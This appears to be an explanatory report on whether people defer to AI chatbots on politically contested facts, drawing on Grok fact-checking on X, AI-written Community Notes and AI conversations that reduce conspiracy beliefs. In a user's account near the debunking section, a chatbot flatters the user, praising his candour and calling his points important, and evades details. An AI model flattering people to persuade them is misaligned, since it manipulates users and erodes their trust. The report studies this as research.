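# Do people defer to AI as a neutral arbiter of politically contested facts?

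## What would it mean to defer to an AI on a contested fact?

A chatbot is a program that uses a large language model, a statistical system trained on very large amounts of text, to answer questions in ordinary language. People ask chatbots about factual disputes that divide political camps, such as whether fraud decided an election, how many people soldiers killed in a village, or whether a tax cut paid for itself. A contested fact is a claim that the camps continue to disagree about even though evidence can settle it, at least in principle. An arbiter is a source that people on both sides accept as entitled to settle such a dispute. A chatbot could change many minds without being an arbiter if it did so only by giving good arguments, so why people change their minds matters here as much as how far their views move.

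### Facts and values in the same dispute

Two people might disagree about whether a rise in the minimum wage was a mistake. One says it increased unemployment and was a mistake, and the other says it did not and was worth it. Whether the rise increased unemployment is a factual question, though a hard one, because answering it requires estimating what would have happened without the rise. Whether it was worth it also depends on how much weight to give better pay for many workers against lost jobs for a few, so the two could agree on every number and still disagree about that.

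Real surveys mix questions of fact with questions of value. CEPR's *Views on the minimum wage show economics to be an inexact science*, a commentary from a network of economists, notes that in 2012 and 2014 economists largely agreed that President Obama's stimulus had reduced unemployment and had been beneficial, although the political right strongly opposed it. The effect on unemployment is within economists' expertise, but whether the stimulus was beneficial also depends on whose gains and losses matter, which they have no special standing to judge. The philosopher Worsnip argues similarly in *Deference to Experts* that knowing which policies maximise GDP does not make someone an expert on whether it ought to be maximised. He adds that experts who blur this line risk feeding distrust of experts in general. Likewise, a chatbot can be right about the jobs figures without being an authority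 on whether the policy was worth it.

A contested fact may still be unsettled. CEPR notes that standard theory predicts job losses from a minimum wage, but that many economists moved away from that prediction when conflicting results came in. Some words also combine a fact with a judgment. How many villagers died and who shot them are factual questions, but calling the deaths a "massacre" also applies a definition and condemns the killings. An arbiter has to separate the factual questions from the judgment before answering.

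### Deference and persuasion

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any change of belief that a message causes, whether through its arguments or through trust in its source. Deference is the narrower case of accepting a verdict because of who gave it, beyond what the reasons offered would justify. A patient who accepts a diagnosis without understanding the scan is deferring to the doctor, and is usually right to do so. As Worsnip puts it, the word of a reliable source is itself evidence.

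Philosophers disagree about how far deference should go. On the strong view, a layperson facing real experts should set aside their own judgment altogether, because if the expert assesses the evidence better, mixing in the layperson's assessment will on average make the result less accurate. Jennifer Lackey objects that this leaves no room to reject an expert statement that is plainly absurd. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the debate to AI and rejects the strong view. He argues that users often cannot see how an AI system reached its output, and that the system shows none of the hesitation that reveals where a human expert is unsure, so a user who has set aside their own judgment has little chance of noticing an error. Lange would have users treat the output as one reason among others and defer unless the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved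 reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system probably missed.

These exceptions arise more often in political disputes than in reading X-rays, because suspicion of bias is usually part of the dispute. Worsnip also notes, about experts generally, that checking a source's track record requires some independent way of knowing the right answers. Two camps that disagree about the answers will therefore work out different track records for the same chatbot.

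Someone who has deferred to an AI looks the same from the outside as someone convinced by an argument, since both now believe something new. Four kinds of observation help to tell them apart.

- Change the source label. In a source-label experiment the message stays the same, word for word, and only the stated author changes, so any difference in belief comes from the name.
- Give a bare verdict. The word "false" with no reasons attached offers nothing to be persuaded by except its source.
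- Give a wrong verdict. A person who weighs the evidence should resist at least some of these, and a person who defers will follow them. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, had US adults check headlines with chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and found that trust in a headline moved towards the verdict even when the verdict was wrong. Those chatbots also gave reasons and cited articles, though, so some participants may have believed a bad argument rather than deferred.
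- Let people choose. In the second experiment by He and colleagues, 293 people picked one of two chatbots after seeing examples of the news outlets that each would draw on. The left-leaning one attracted 88.8% of liberals, and the right-leaning one 64.2% of conservatives. If each camp brings its own referee, neither referee is an arbiter, however willingly its own side defers to it.

### A simple model of a bare verdict

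Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, shows what trust does here. Write the reader's doubt as odds: the probability that the claim is false, divided by the probability that it is true. Let *a* be the chance, in the reader's opinion, that the arbiter would say "false" if the claim were false, and *b* the chance that it would say "false" if the claim were true. When the arbiter says "false":

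odds that the claim is false, after the verdict = odds before the verdict × *a*/*b*

Suppose Ruth and Carl both think a claim is 70% likely to be true, so their odds that it is false are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The arbiter then rejects the claim. Ruth thinks the arbiter rejects nine in ten false claims and one in ten true ones, so *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1, and the ratio is 9. Her odds rise to about 3.9, and her belief in the claim drops from 70% to about 21%. Carl suspects the arbiter is biased against his side and would reject its claims largely regardless of whether they are true. He puts *a* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.6, so the ratio is only about 1.6, and his belief drops to about 60%.

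Carl and Ruth both reason correctly, but from different estimates. Carl's estimate of how often the arbiter catches a falsehood, *a*, is higher than Ruth's. He discounts its verdict because of *b*, his estimate of how often it condemns a true claim. If *a* and *b* were equal, the verdict would give him no evidence either way, and he would stay at 70%.

An argument that the reader can check avoids this problem. Suppose the claim is that a county counted more votes than it had registered voters, and the chatbot replies with the two official totals and where to find them. Carl looks them up and finds 52,000 registered voters and 41,000 votes. He can now ask how likely he would be to find those totals if the claim were true, without considering the chatbot's politics. If he judges them nine times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, his probability that the claim is true falls to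 21%, the same as Ruth's, without any change in his opinion of the chatbot.

Carl can check the evidence, but he still has to take some things on trust. He has to look up the totals himself, or he is relying on the chatbot again. He also has to trust the county's records. And because the chatbot chose which evidence to show him, he depends on it not to have left out contrary evidence.

The model so far treats *a* and *b* as fixed, but a verdict is also evidence about the arbiter. Suppose a reader thinks the arbiter is equally likely to be the fair one Ruth imagines or the slanted one Carl imagines. If she thought the claim 70% likely to be true, a verdict of "false" lowers that to 47% and raises her suspicion that the arbiter is slanted from 50% to 67%. For a reader who also started at 50% suspicion but thought the claim only 30% likely, the same verdict raises suspicion to 56%. The two readers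 agreed about the arbiter before the verdict and disagree after it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) formally derives the general result and credits the intuition to Gentzkow and Shapiro, who observed in 2006 that perfectly consistent reasoners show a form of confirmation bias when they are unsure how good a news source is.

Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024) simulated a richer version of this in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization*. Two simulated groups began with the same opinion of an authority, but one thought a set of claims 80% likely to be true on average and the other 20%. The authority then debunked five claims from that set. Across 243 pairs of groups with varying starting assumptions, the two sides reached agreement in only a minority. Agreement was more likely when the groups held their views loosely,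 believed that the authority cared about accuracy, and thought it was impartial or even biased toward the side it was correcting. In the other pairs the disagreement persisted, and in some the groups also came to disagree about the authority, which led them to disagree on a new topic where they had initially agreed. The share of failures depends on the starting values the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often debunking fails in real life. The study is useful because it separates two parts of credibility, caring about the truth and being impartial, and shows that they have different effects.

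Experiments suggest that people reason roughly like this. In *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025), US participants discounted advice from selfish speakers who stood to gain by misleading them, and discounted it less when the speaker seemed benevolent, much as a rational model predicts. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) is less comforting because the trust it found was itself partisan. People were swayed more by news favourable to their own party than by unfavourable news because they trusted its source more.

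### How researchers measure a change of belief

In a typical study, a participant rates a claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), reads a message or talks with a chatbot, and rates the claim again. The rating can also change for other reasons. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and some participants guess what the researcher hopes to see and answer accordingly. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to a treatment group or to a control group, which does everything except the part being tested. If belief falls by an average of 20 points in the treatment group and 2 in the control group, the effect is 18 points.

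To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide that difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. The result is called the effect size, written *d* or *g*. If the difference is 18 points and the standard deviation is 24 points, the effect size is 0.75.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026, each of whom held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person rated that belief, had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), and rated it again. Before the conversation, three groups read a message about ChatGPT's possible biases, while the control group saw a blank screen. In the control group, agreement fell by 1.20 points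 on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.84 standard deviations. Because all four groups talked to ChatGPT, comparing them isolates the effect of the messages, not the effect of the conversation. The 1.20-point drop is a before-and-after change in people chosen because they held the belief, and some of it might have happened without any conversation.

Other designs need more than one comparison. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, a set of experiments from the summer of 2021, gave some participants no message, some a piece of misinformation, and some the misinformation followed by a correction. Researchers can compare the three groups to measure how much harm the misinformation did and how much of it the correction undid. A good study also measures belief in true claims. A fact-checker that made people doubt everything equally would score well on false claims but be useless,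 so researchers measure discernment, the gap between a person's belief in true claims and in false ones.

### What human fact-checkers had already shown

Fact-checks mostly work even on people who distrust the fact-checker, although the model above might lead one to expect otherwise. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They found that the fact-checks lowered false belief by at least 0.59 points on a 5-point scale, while the misinformation had raised it by less than 0.07 points. Most of the fact-checks' effects remained more than two weeks later.

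The United States is the harder case, because Republicans trust fact-checkers much less than Democrats do. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) summarises 21 experiments that Cameron Martel and David Rand of MIT ran there in 2021 and 2022 with 14,133 people. Warning labels cut belief in false headlines by 27.6% relative to the control group. Even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels cut belief by 12.9%. He and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature, report that people in all partisan groups generally move towards the truth after a correction, and that "backfire", where a correction strengthens the false belief, is uncommon.

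Martel and Rand offer five possible explanations for why fact-checkers' warnings sway even people who distrust fact-checkers, and two of them bear directly on deference. One is that people may trust fact-checkers' skill while distrusting their choice of what to check. In the model, a checker who checks only one party's claims but never condemns a true one has a *b* near zero, and each of its verdicts deserves belief even though its output as a whole is lopsided. The other is that the warning may prompt people to look at the headline again and notice for themselves that it is implausible. If so, even a bare verdict can sway people who aren't deferring to it, and the second test in the list above doesn't isolate deference as well as it seems to. Their remaining suggestions are that people can accept one correction while staying sceptical in general, that people fear for their reputation, and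 that some Republicans' professed distrust is a show of loyalty more than a real opinion.

These findings conflict less with the simulations by Radkani and colleagues than they might seem to. Both camps can move towards the truth and still remain far apart. People also give up belief in a headline they have just read more easily than a conviction about whether an election was stolen.

The evidence that a correction's source matters is also weaker than one would expect. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence for warning labels as sparse and mixed, and *Trust the crowd*, which used claims about homelessness, found that fact-checks by ordinary users reduced confidence in misinformation as well as those by experts. Decades of persuasion research, which DiGiuseppe and Robison trace to Carl Hovland and colleagues in 1953, do show that people discount sources they see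 as politically motivated, but they seem to discount fact-checks from such sources only partly.

### The machine heuristic

People might not apply even that discount to an AI if they assumed it had no side to take. *The MAIN Model*, a 2008 chapter on how young people judge what they find online, called this idea the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that if a machine chose something, the choice must be objective and free of ideological bias. In Carl's terms, it is a reason to set *b* low.

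The chapter's evidence was an experiment in which people read identical online news stories and were told that news editors, the computer, other users or they themselves had selected them. People rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had, but stories attributed to other users were rated highest. The experiment concerned how stories were chosen, not whether they were true, and it did not test the machine heuristic, which was a likely explanation for the result. The chapter also predicts that a human-like interface will weaken the effect, so it is unclear how far the effect applies to a chatbot that converses like a person.

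Later work added negative beliefs about machines to the machine heuristic. *Machine heuristic* (2024) used three studies with 1,129 people in total to build a questionnaire measuring it, and found that people describe machines as expert, efficient and fair, but also as rigid and superfluous. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) distinguish a positive version, the belief that machines are more accurate than people, from a negative one, the belief that machines cannot make nuanced judgments. If that is right, the same person might accept a chatbot's count of ballots and dismiss its opinion on whether a killing was a massacre.

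He and colleagues suggest the machine heuristic as one reason their participants followed chatbots whose politics they did not share. Their experiments had no human fact-checker for comparison, so they cannot separate the heuristic's effect from that of the chatbots' arguments. Doing so requires an experiment that varies the source label and the arguments independently.

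## Who asks chatbots to settle political disputes, and what answers do they get?

Most Americans don't ask chatbots political questions, but those who do often want to check a claim. In October 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 US adults, and 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Of those users, 71%, or about 6% of all adults, were checking whether something they had heard or read elsewhere was accurate.

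Polls that ask broader questions get higher figures. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 21% of US adults had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 US adults, asked about politics in general and found that 24% used chatbots to fact-check something they had seen or heard, 8% used them to gather information to win an argument, and 56% never used them for politics. The 8% figure may be too low, because some respondents may not have wanted to admit to that motive.

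Few Americans say they would be very likely to consider information factual if an AI bot had verified it. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 US adults in July and August, 9% said so, compared with 49% for verification by scientists, 19% for federal agencies and 17% for the media. The figure for AI was the lowest on the list. Chatbots were also the least trusted of 15 sources of information about the government. To check news about the midterm elections, 4% would go first to a chatbot and 37% to an internet search, although many searches now also return an AI-written summary.

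These answers suggest that people are far from accepting chatbots as arbiters. But what people say about AI in general may not predict how they respond to a particular verdict, since fact-checkers' labels swayed even people who distrusted fact-checkers.

### Requests under posts on X

X, Elon Musk's social network, provides the best record of what people ask chatbots, because the questions are public. Since March 2025, users have been able to reply to a post and tag Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, and Grok posts an answer underneath. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar bot there.

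Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) gathered the English-language fact-checking requests that users sent to the two bots between February and September 2025 for their paper *@Grok Is This True?*. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that the paper's latest version, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 requests. In the February 2026 version, these requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mainly concerned politics, economics and current events. The news site Indicator, drawing on the same research, reported that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

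In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) report a higher share of verification requests, 17.8%. They used a language model, Google's Gemma 3, to sort a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 by purpose. Their category may be broader than Renault and colleagues', and their data come from Grok's first three months on X, when many people were trying it out. Just over half of the messages were in languages other than English, so counting only English requests misses much of the activity.

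Republicans and Democrats favour different bots. Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republican than Democratic, and that the reverse was true for Perplexity. Choices in an experiment by He and colleagues split similarly.

Yet Grok did not reliably side with Republicans. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and ordinary people. Because users choose which posts to question, the bots' ratings don't measure how accurate each party's posts are overall.

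### Sincere and rhetorical requests

Some people ask for a fact-check without wanting to know the answer. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 messages from January and February 2026 in which users tagged Grok with a phrase such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". They used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to assess whether each message was a sincere request, and it classified 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question.

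In such cases the user may want help winning an argument more than a neutral judgment. Suppose someone posts that a city's murder rate has doubled, and a critic who has already seen the police figures replies by asking Grok whether this is true. The critic is sure of the answer and wants Grok to contradict the post in front of its readers. If Grok does so, his agreement with it is not evidence of deference, because he held the same view before he asked. But his request suggests he thinks his opponent or the audience might respect Grok's answer, since otherwise he would have little reason to ask for it publicly.

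The 24.4% figure is rough because Claude had only the original post and the user's message to classify. The message was almost always just "is this true?", which reads the same whether the user is curious or sarcastic. The critic in the example would probably be classified as sincere. Other teams found less joking, though they measured different things. Bobek and colleagues labelled 9.9% of all messages to Grok as humour, and Renault and colleagues excluded roughly 5% of answers as humorous.

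Bobek and colleagues classified another 12.5% of messages as debate, in which users challenged a view or looked for arguments to support one. Debate made up 18.6% of messages from people who appeared in the sample more than once and 10.3% from those who appeared once. Verification was less common among the repeat users (15% against 20.2%). Frequent Grok users therefore seem to argue with it, or use it to argue with others, more than newcomers do.

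They also report that 76.8% of users in their sample asked Grok only once, but the true share of repeat users is probably higher. The sample contains 169,137 exchanges from nearly three months. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, a study of posts from June 2025, counted about 450,000 posts by Grok in four days. The sample is therefore a small fraction of the total, and someone who appears in it once may have asked many times.

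The median Grok reply in the sample received 44 views and no likes, so a user who calls on Grok against an opponent usually reaches few people beyond those already in the conversation.

### What the bots answer

Wack and Warren found that Grok confirmed doubted posts about as often as it rejected them. It gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them to be true. Such verdicts can help people who wrongly doubt a true claim, but professional fact-checkers, who choose the claims they examine, rarely publish them. Across 39 organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true".

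The 51.4% figure describes Grok's verdicts, and tossing a coin would give nearly the same result. As a check, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model assess a sample of the same posts. In the cases it could resolve, its verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of Grok's "false" ones.

Grok named a source or provided a link in 30.4% of its answers, referred vaguely to reports or searches in 59.8%, and cited nothing in 9.8%. An answer without a named source can still give reasons, but a suspicious reader would have to find the evidence themselves.

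Grok's verdicts matched those of professional fact-checkers almost as often as the professionals' verdicts matched each other, according to the latest figures from Renault and colleagues. Three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok-3, a model that xAI has since replaced, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time.

That near-tie is less impressive than it sounds, because a single source can agree with fact-checkers more often than they agree with each other. When two fact-checkers call a post false and the third calls it misleading, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a source that answers "false" agrees with two of the three fact-checkers. By simple arithmetic, a source that always gave the most common verdict among the three would have agreed with a fact-checker between 73% and 80% of the time, well above Grok's rate. The fact-checkers'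 disagreement also suggests that many of these posts had no obvious verdict.

Grok and Perplexity also often disagreed. In the February 2026 version of the paper, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. For 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. Wack and Warren's check found much closer agreement, but it used later answers from Grok and a different Perplexity model, and its percentages exclude cases that Perplexity could not resolve.

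Grok also gave contradictory answers. In June 2025, after Iran struck back at Israel, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, was viewed 6.8 million times. The man who uploaded it insisted that it was real and challenged others to check with Grok. When he asked Grok himself, its answer contradicted him. Other users kept asking, and DFRLab compared 312 of the replies. Before volunteers attached a correction to the post, 31% of Grok's replies said that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Some replies placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute.

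Two users who each received one of those early replies at random would have had about a 43% chance of getting different answers on whether the video showed the Tel Aviv airport. Users who disliked an answer could also ask again until they got one they preferred. The replies improved once Grok could cite the volunteers' correction, which it did 67 times, though a few still called the video real. DFRLab also examined more than 170 replies about a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. The airport case therefore shows how unstable a chatbot's verdict can be when news is breaking and the evidence is an image, but it doesn't give a general error rate.

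More recent models still make mistakes of this kind. Manipulated content spread much further in the war that began in February 2026, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). That month Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to publish on. It found multiple errors, such as chatbots wrongly placing footage in Iran or Israel. Chatbots also make mistakes about facts that no party disputes. In a US test of seven chatbots, 14% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

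### AI-written notes that both sides rate

The correction under the airport video came from Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past find it helpful. This makes Community Notes the closest thing on X to an arbiter, but it is slow and covers few posts. Only 3.3% of the posts that Wack and Warren studied displayed a note, and the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, whereas Grok's median reply took 59 seconds.

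Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that fewer people requested, wrote and rated notes in the three months after Grok's launch than they had projected from earlier activity. Bobek and colleagues found no clear link between how many times users asked Grok about a post and whether the post received a helpful note. That doesn't rule out an overall decline, because volunteers could be losing interest in the whole system.

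An AI can also write the notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a system from November 2025 to January 2026 that searched for evidence about posts X users had flagged, wrote 1,614 notes and published them labeled as AI-written. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers. From each volunteer's past ratings, X estimates a number that corresponds closely to a position on the political left or right.

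Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI's notes to human ones on average. Li and Bakker counted "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. In one of their models, the AI's notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. The reasons raters selected suggest they found the AI's notes less opinionated and better sourced.

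X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI's notes, 13% compared with 18% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of the gap. AI writers could access a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness (0.21 compared with 0.18).

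The trial shows that people with different politics can approve of the same AI-written correction, even when they know an AI wrote it. The AI's notes differed from the human ones in both label and writing, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. The raters had also volunteered to judge corrections, and someone can find a note helpful without changing their mind about the post.

### From requests to beliefs

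Records of use don't show what people believed afterwards. Wack and Warren did not observe whether users accepted Grok's answers, and Bobek and colleagues did not measure trust. A user who stops replying after a verdict may have changed their mind, dismissed the answer or left for an unrelated reason, and one who argues back may still have become less sure.

Asking users what they believed before and after reading Grok's verdict wouldn't show whether the verdict changed their minds. Many people who ask Grok about a post already doubt the claim, and they might have abandoned it anyway after reading the other replies. Only a randomised experiment can isolate the verdict's effect.

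Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered study with 1,592 US participants, meaning that they filed their plan before collecting the data and so could not pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. The bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses split along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity.

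This counts against the simplest version of the machine heuristic. Grok and Perplexity are both machines, so participants must have been responding to something more specific than that. Musk's political reputation is an obvious possible explanation, but the experiment did not test it. In terms of the earlier model, Republicans and Democrats seem to have given Grok different values of *a* and *b*.

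The Perplexity result is more encouraging for anyone who hopes AI could serve as an arbiter. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to ask it for fact-checks on X, but in the experiment the two parties responded similarly to its name. A bot can therefore draw more users from one party without its fact-checks becoming less effective with the other.

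## Can a conversation with an AI weaken belief in a conspiracy theory?

A fact-check from Grok is usually one short reply. In a longer conversation, a person can explain why they believe a claim, and the chatbot can respond to those reasons. Researchers have tested this kind of debunking mainly on conspiracy theories, which attribute an event to a secret plot by powerful people. Some have little to do with party politics, such as the theory that Princess Diana was murdered. Others divide the parties sharply, such as the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election.

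Research before 2024 gave little reason to expect that talking to an AI would do much to weaken conspiracy beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, Science, September 2024) cites a review that pooled 273 measurements of attempts to reduce such beliefs and found an average effect of only *g* = 0.16. A popular explanation was that conspiracy theories meet emotional needs, such as a wish for certainty or control, so evidence against them makes little difference. Costello and colleagues suspected that the evidence had been too general. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a leaflet that addresses one person's reasons may miss the other's.

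### How the experiment worked

The first study ran in January 2024 with paid American volunteers from an online panel. It had four steps.

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory that they found credible, along with the evidence that had led them to believe it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, condensed the description into one sentence. Participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).
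3. A random 60% of participants discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. The model had their reasons and their rating, and its instructions were to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the belief. The other 40% talked to the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.
4. Participants rated the same sentence again.

The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The model could not search the internet, so it relied on what it had learned in training. Its replies often ran to several paragraphs.

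The analysis covered only people who described an actual conspiracy theory, rated it at 50 or above, and accepted the model's summary as accurate. High ratings like these tend to fall on their own, and the unrelated conversations show by how much.

### One conversation, turn by turn

Justin Dollman's *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025) describes a conversation of this kind from the user's side. Dollman did not take part in the experiment but used DebunkBot, a public website that the researchers built around the same procedure. He reproduces DebunkBot's instructions and parts of his exchange.

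Dollman put forward the theory that the virus behind COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, citing the first outbreak's closeness to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In its first reply, the model welcomed his openness to other views and called it natural to question such coincidences. When he said that he distrusted large organisations and that scientists might be biased, the model called these important points. It began its third reply by praising his candour.

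Dollman found the tone friendly, like customer service, and the replies long and a little evasive when he pressed for details. About three quarters of the way through, he asked for the one piece of evidence that most damaged the laboratory theory, and the answer was the most convincing thing the model had produced. He concluded that the model was too reactive, because it argued on the believer's terms and did not put its best evidence first.

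Other replies in the 2024 experiment were more specific. One participant believed that Diana was killed so that Prince Charles could remarry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024), the model replied that Charles waited eight years after her death to do so. The participant could check that fact, which addresses only that version of the theory.

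### How far belief fell

In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In relative terms, it fell by 21% in the treatment group and 1% in the control group. In a second study, in February and March 2024, the difference was 12.3 points, with relative falls of 19% and 3%. The headline figure of about 20% comes from these two studies. The difference was 11 points in a smaller supplementary study that used a panel whose members pay less attention to surveys.

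These effects are large for this field. The effect size was *d* = 1.15 in the first study and 0.79 in the second, compared with 0.16 in the earlier review. But this comparison somewhat exaggerates the chatbot's advantage. Much of the earlier research included people who already doubted the theory and so had little belief to lose. Counting only ratings of 50 and above also narrows the spread of answers, so the same drop in points gives a larger *d*. Points are therefore the safer measure for comparing these studies with one another.

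Costello and colleagues contacted the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound in belief. By two months almost a third had dropped out, at nearly the same rate in both groups. The effect would still have been 12.7 points if the 14% the researchers counted as missing the follow-up had fully returned to their original beliefs.

The conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that participants had not discussed. Participants rated 15 well-known theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in the undiscussed ones fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Among those that a participant had initially believed, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group's fall is probably regression to the mean, because this comparison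 included only theories with high initial ratings. The treatment itself therefore lowered belief by about 6 points, and most of that effect remained after two months.

The method also worked on politically divisive theories. Belief that fraud had decided the 2020 election fell by 10.6 points more than in the control group, and belief in theories about the pandemic by 11.8. Participants' political orientation did not consistently change the size of the effect, but the effect was larger among people who trusted AI more or trusted institutions more. In a statistical model of the results, the typical fall was still about 10 points for people with minimal trust in AI, so the conversations also worked on people who were not inclined to defer to a machine.

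The effect was smaller among participants who were more committed to their theory. Among those who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by about 6 points, although this estimate is imprecise and the true drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to 11.

### Were the model's claims true?

A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims the model made in a set of example conversations about 11 of the main types of theory. The checker rated 127 (99.2%) true, one misleading and none false, and found no political bias. This is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was not winning arguments by inventing facts. It is weaker evidence that the arguments were fair, because checking claims one at a time does not reveal relevant facts the model left out. Also, most of the theories were old and famous, and people had been writing rebuttals to them for years before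 the model was trained.

The model was less reliable at writing petitions against each participant's theory, which the researchers had it do in part of the second study to see who would sign. For a participant who thought the government was hiding aliens, it wrote a petition demanding more government transparency about aliens. Other people rated 404 of the petitions, and only 49% were judged by a majority of raters to oppose the theory at all, so the researchers had to abandon the measure.

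A persuasive chatbot could also talk people out of true beliefs. About 1% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Although the model had the same instructions to argue against these theories, belief in them did not fall significantly, and this result differed significantly from the result for other theories. So few people named a real conspiracy, however, that the estimate alone is almost useless, as it is compatible with anything from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise.

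### The expression of concern and the corrected data

The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes Science, gave the paper its Newcomb Cleveland Prize in February 2026. In June the journal attached an expression of concern to the paper. Such a notice warns readers of possible problems while an investigation continues.

In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan describes two faults in the study by Costello and colleagues. The rules for screening participants differed between the paper and the analysis code, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues investigated after learning that others could not easily reproduce some of their figures, and reported the faults to Science themselves. They told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results matching the originals in direction, statistical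 significance and substantive size.

On 29 September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted the corrected data in the public archive Dryad. The screened samples are now 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, down from 774 and 1,553 in the manuscript. The primary analyses cover the 2,044 people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The headline effect is still about 20% and still lasts two months. The more detailed results above come from the 2024 manuscript, and some may have changed slightly.

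It is unclear whether Science has published a formal correction or closed its concern. The authors have evidently prepared a correction, since their full package of corrected materials, in a second archive, includes new figures and replacement supplementary materials. In describing the package, they don't mention a published notice from the journal.

Reanalysing the same data can show that the errors did not produce the result, but testing whether it holds for other people requires new experiments. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, but the article gives no figures. DiGiuseppe and Robison's study also offers some support. They found a large drop in belief in economic misconceptions when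 ChatGPT argued against them, though they had no comparison group that talked about something else.

### Antisemitic theories and the stolen election

Costello, Pennycook and Rand have since extended the method with other colleagues. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) tested it on beliefs with centuries of prejudice behind them, and *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it on theories only days old. The table below shows how much belief fell compared with a group that talked to the model about something else. All participants were US adults.

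| Theories | Date | Model | Believers | Fall in points | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's choice, first study | January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 748 | 16.8* | 1.15* |
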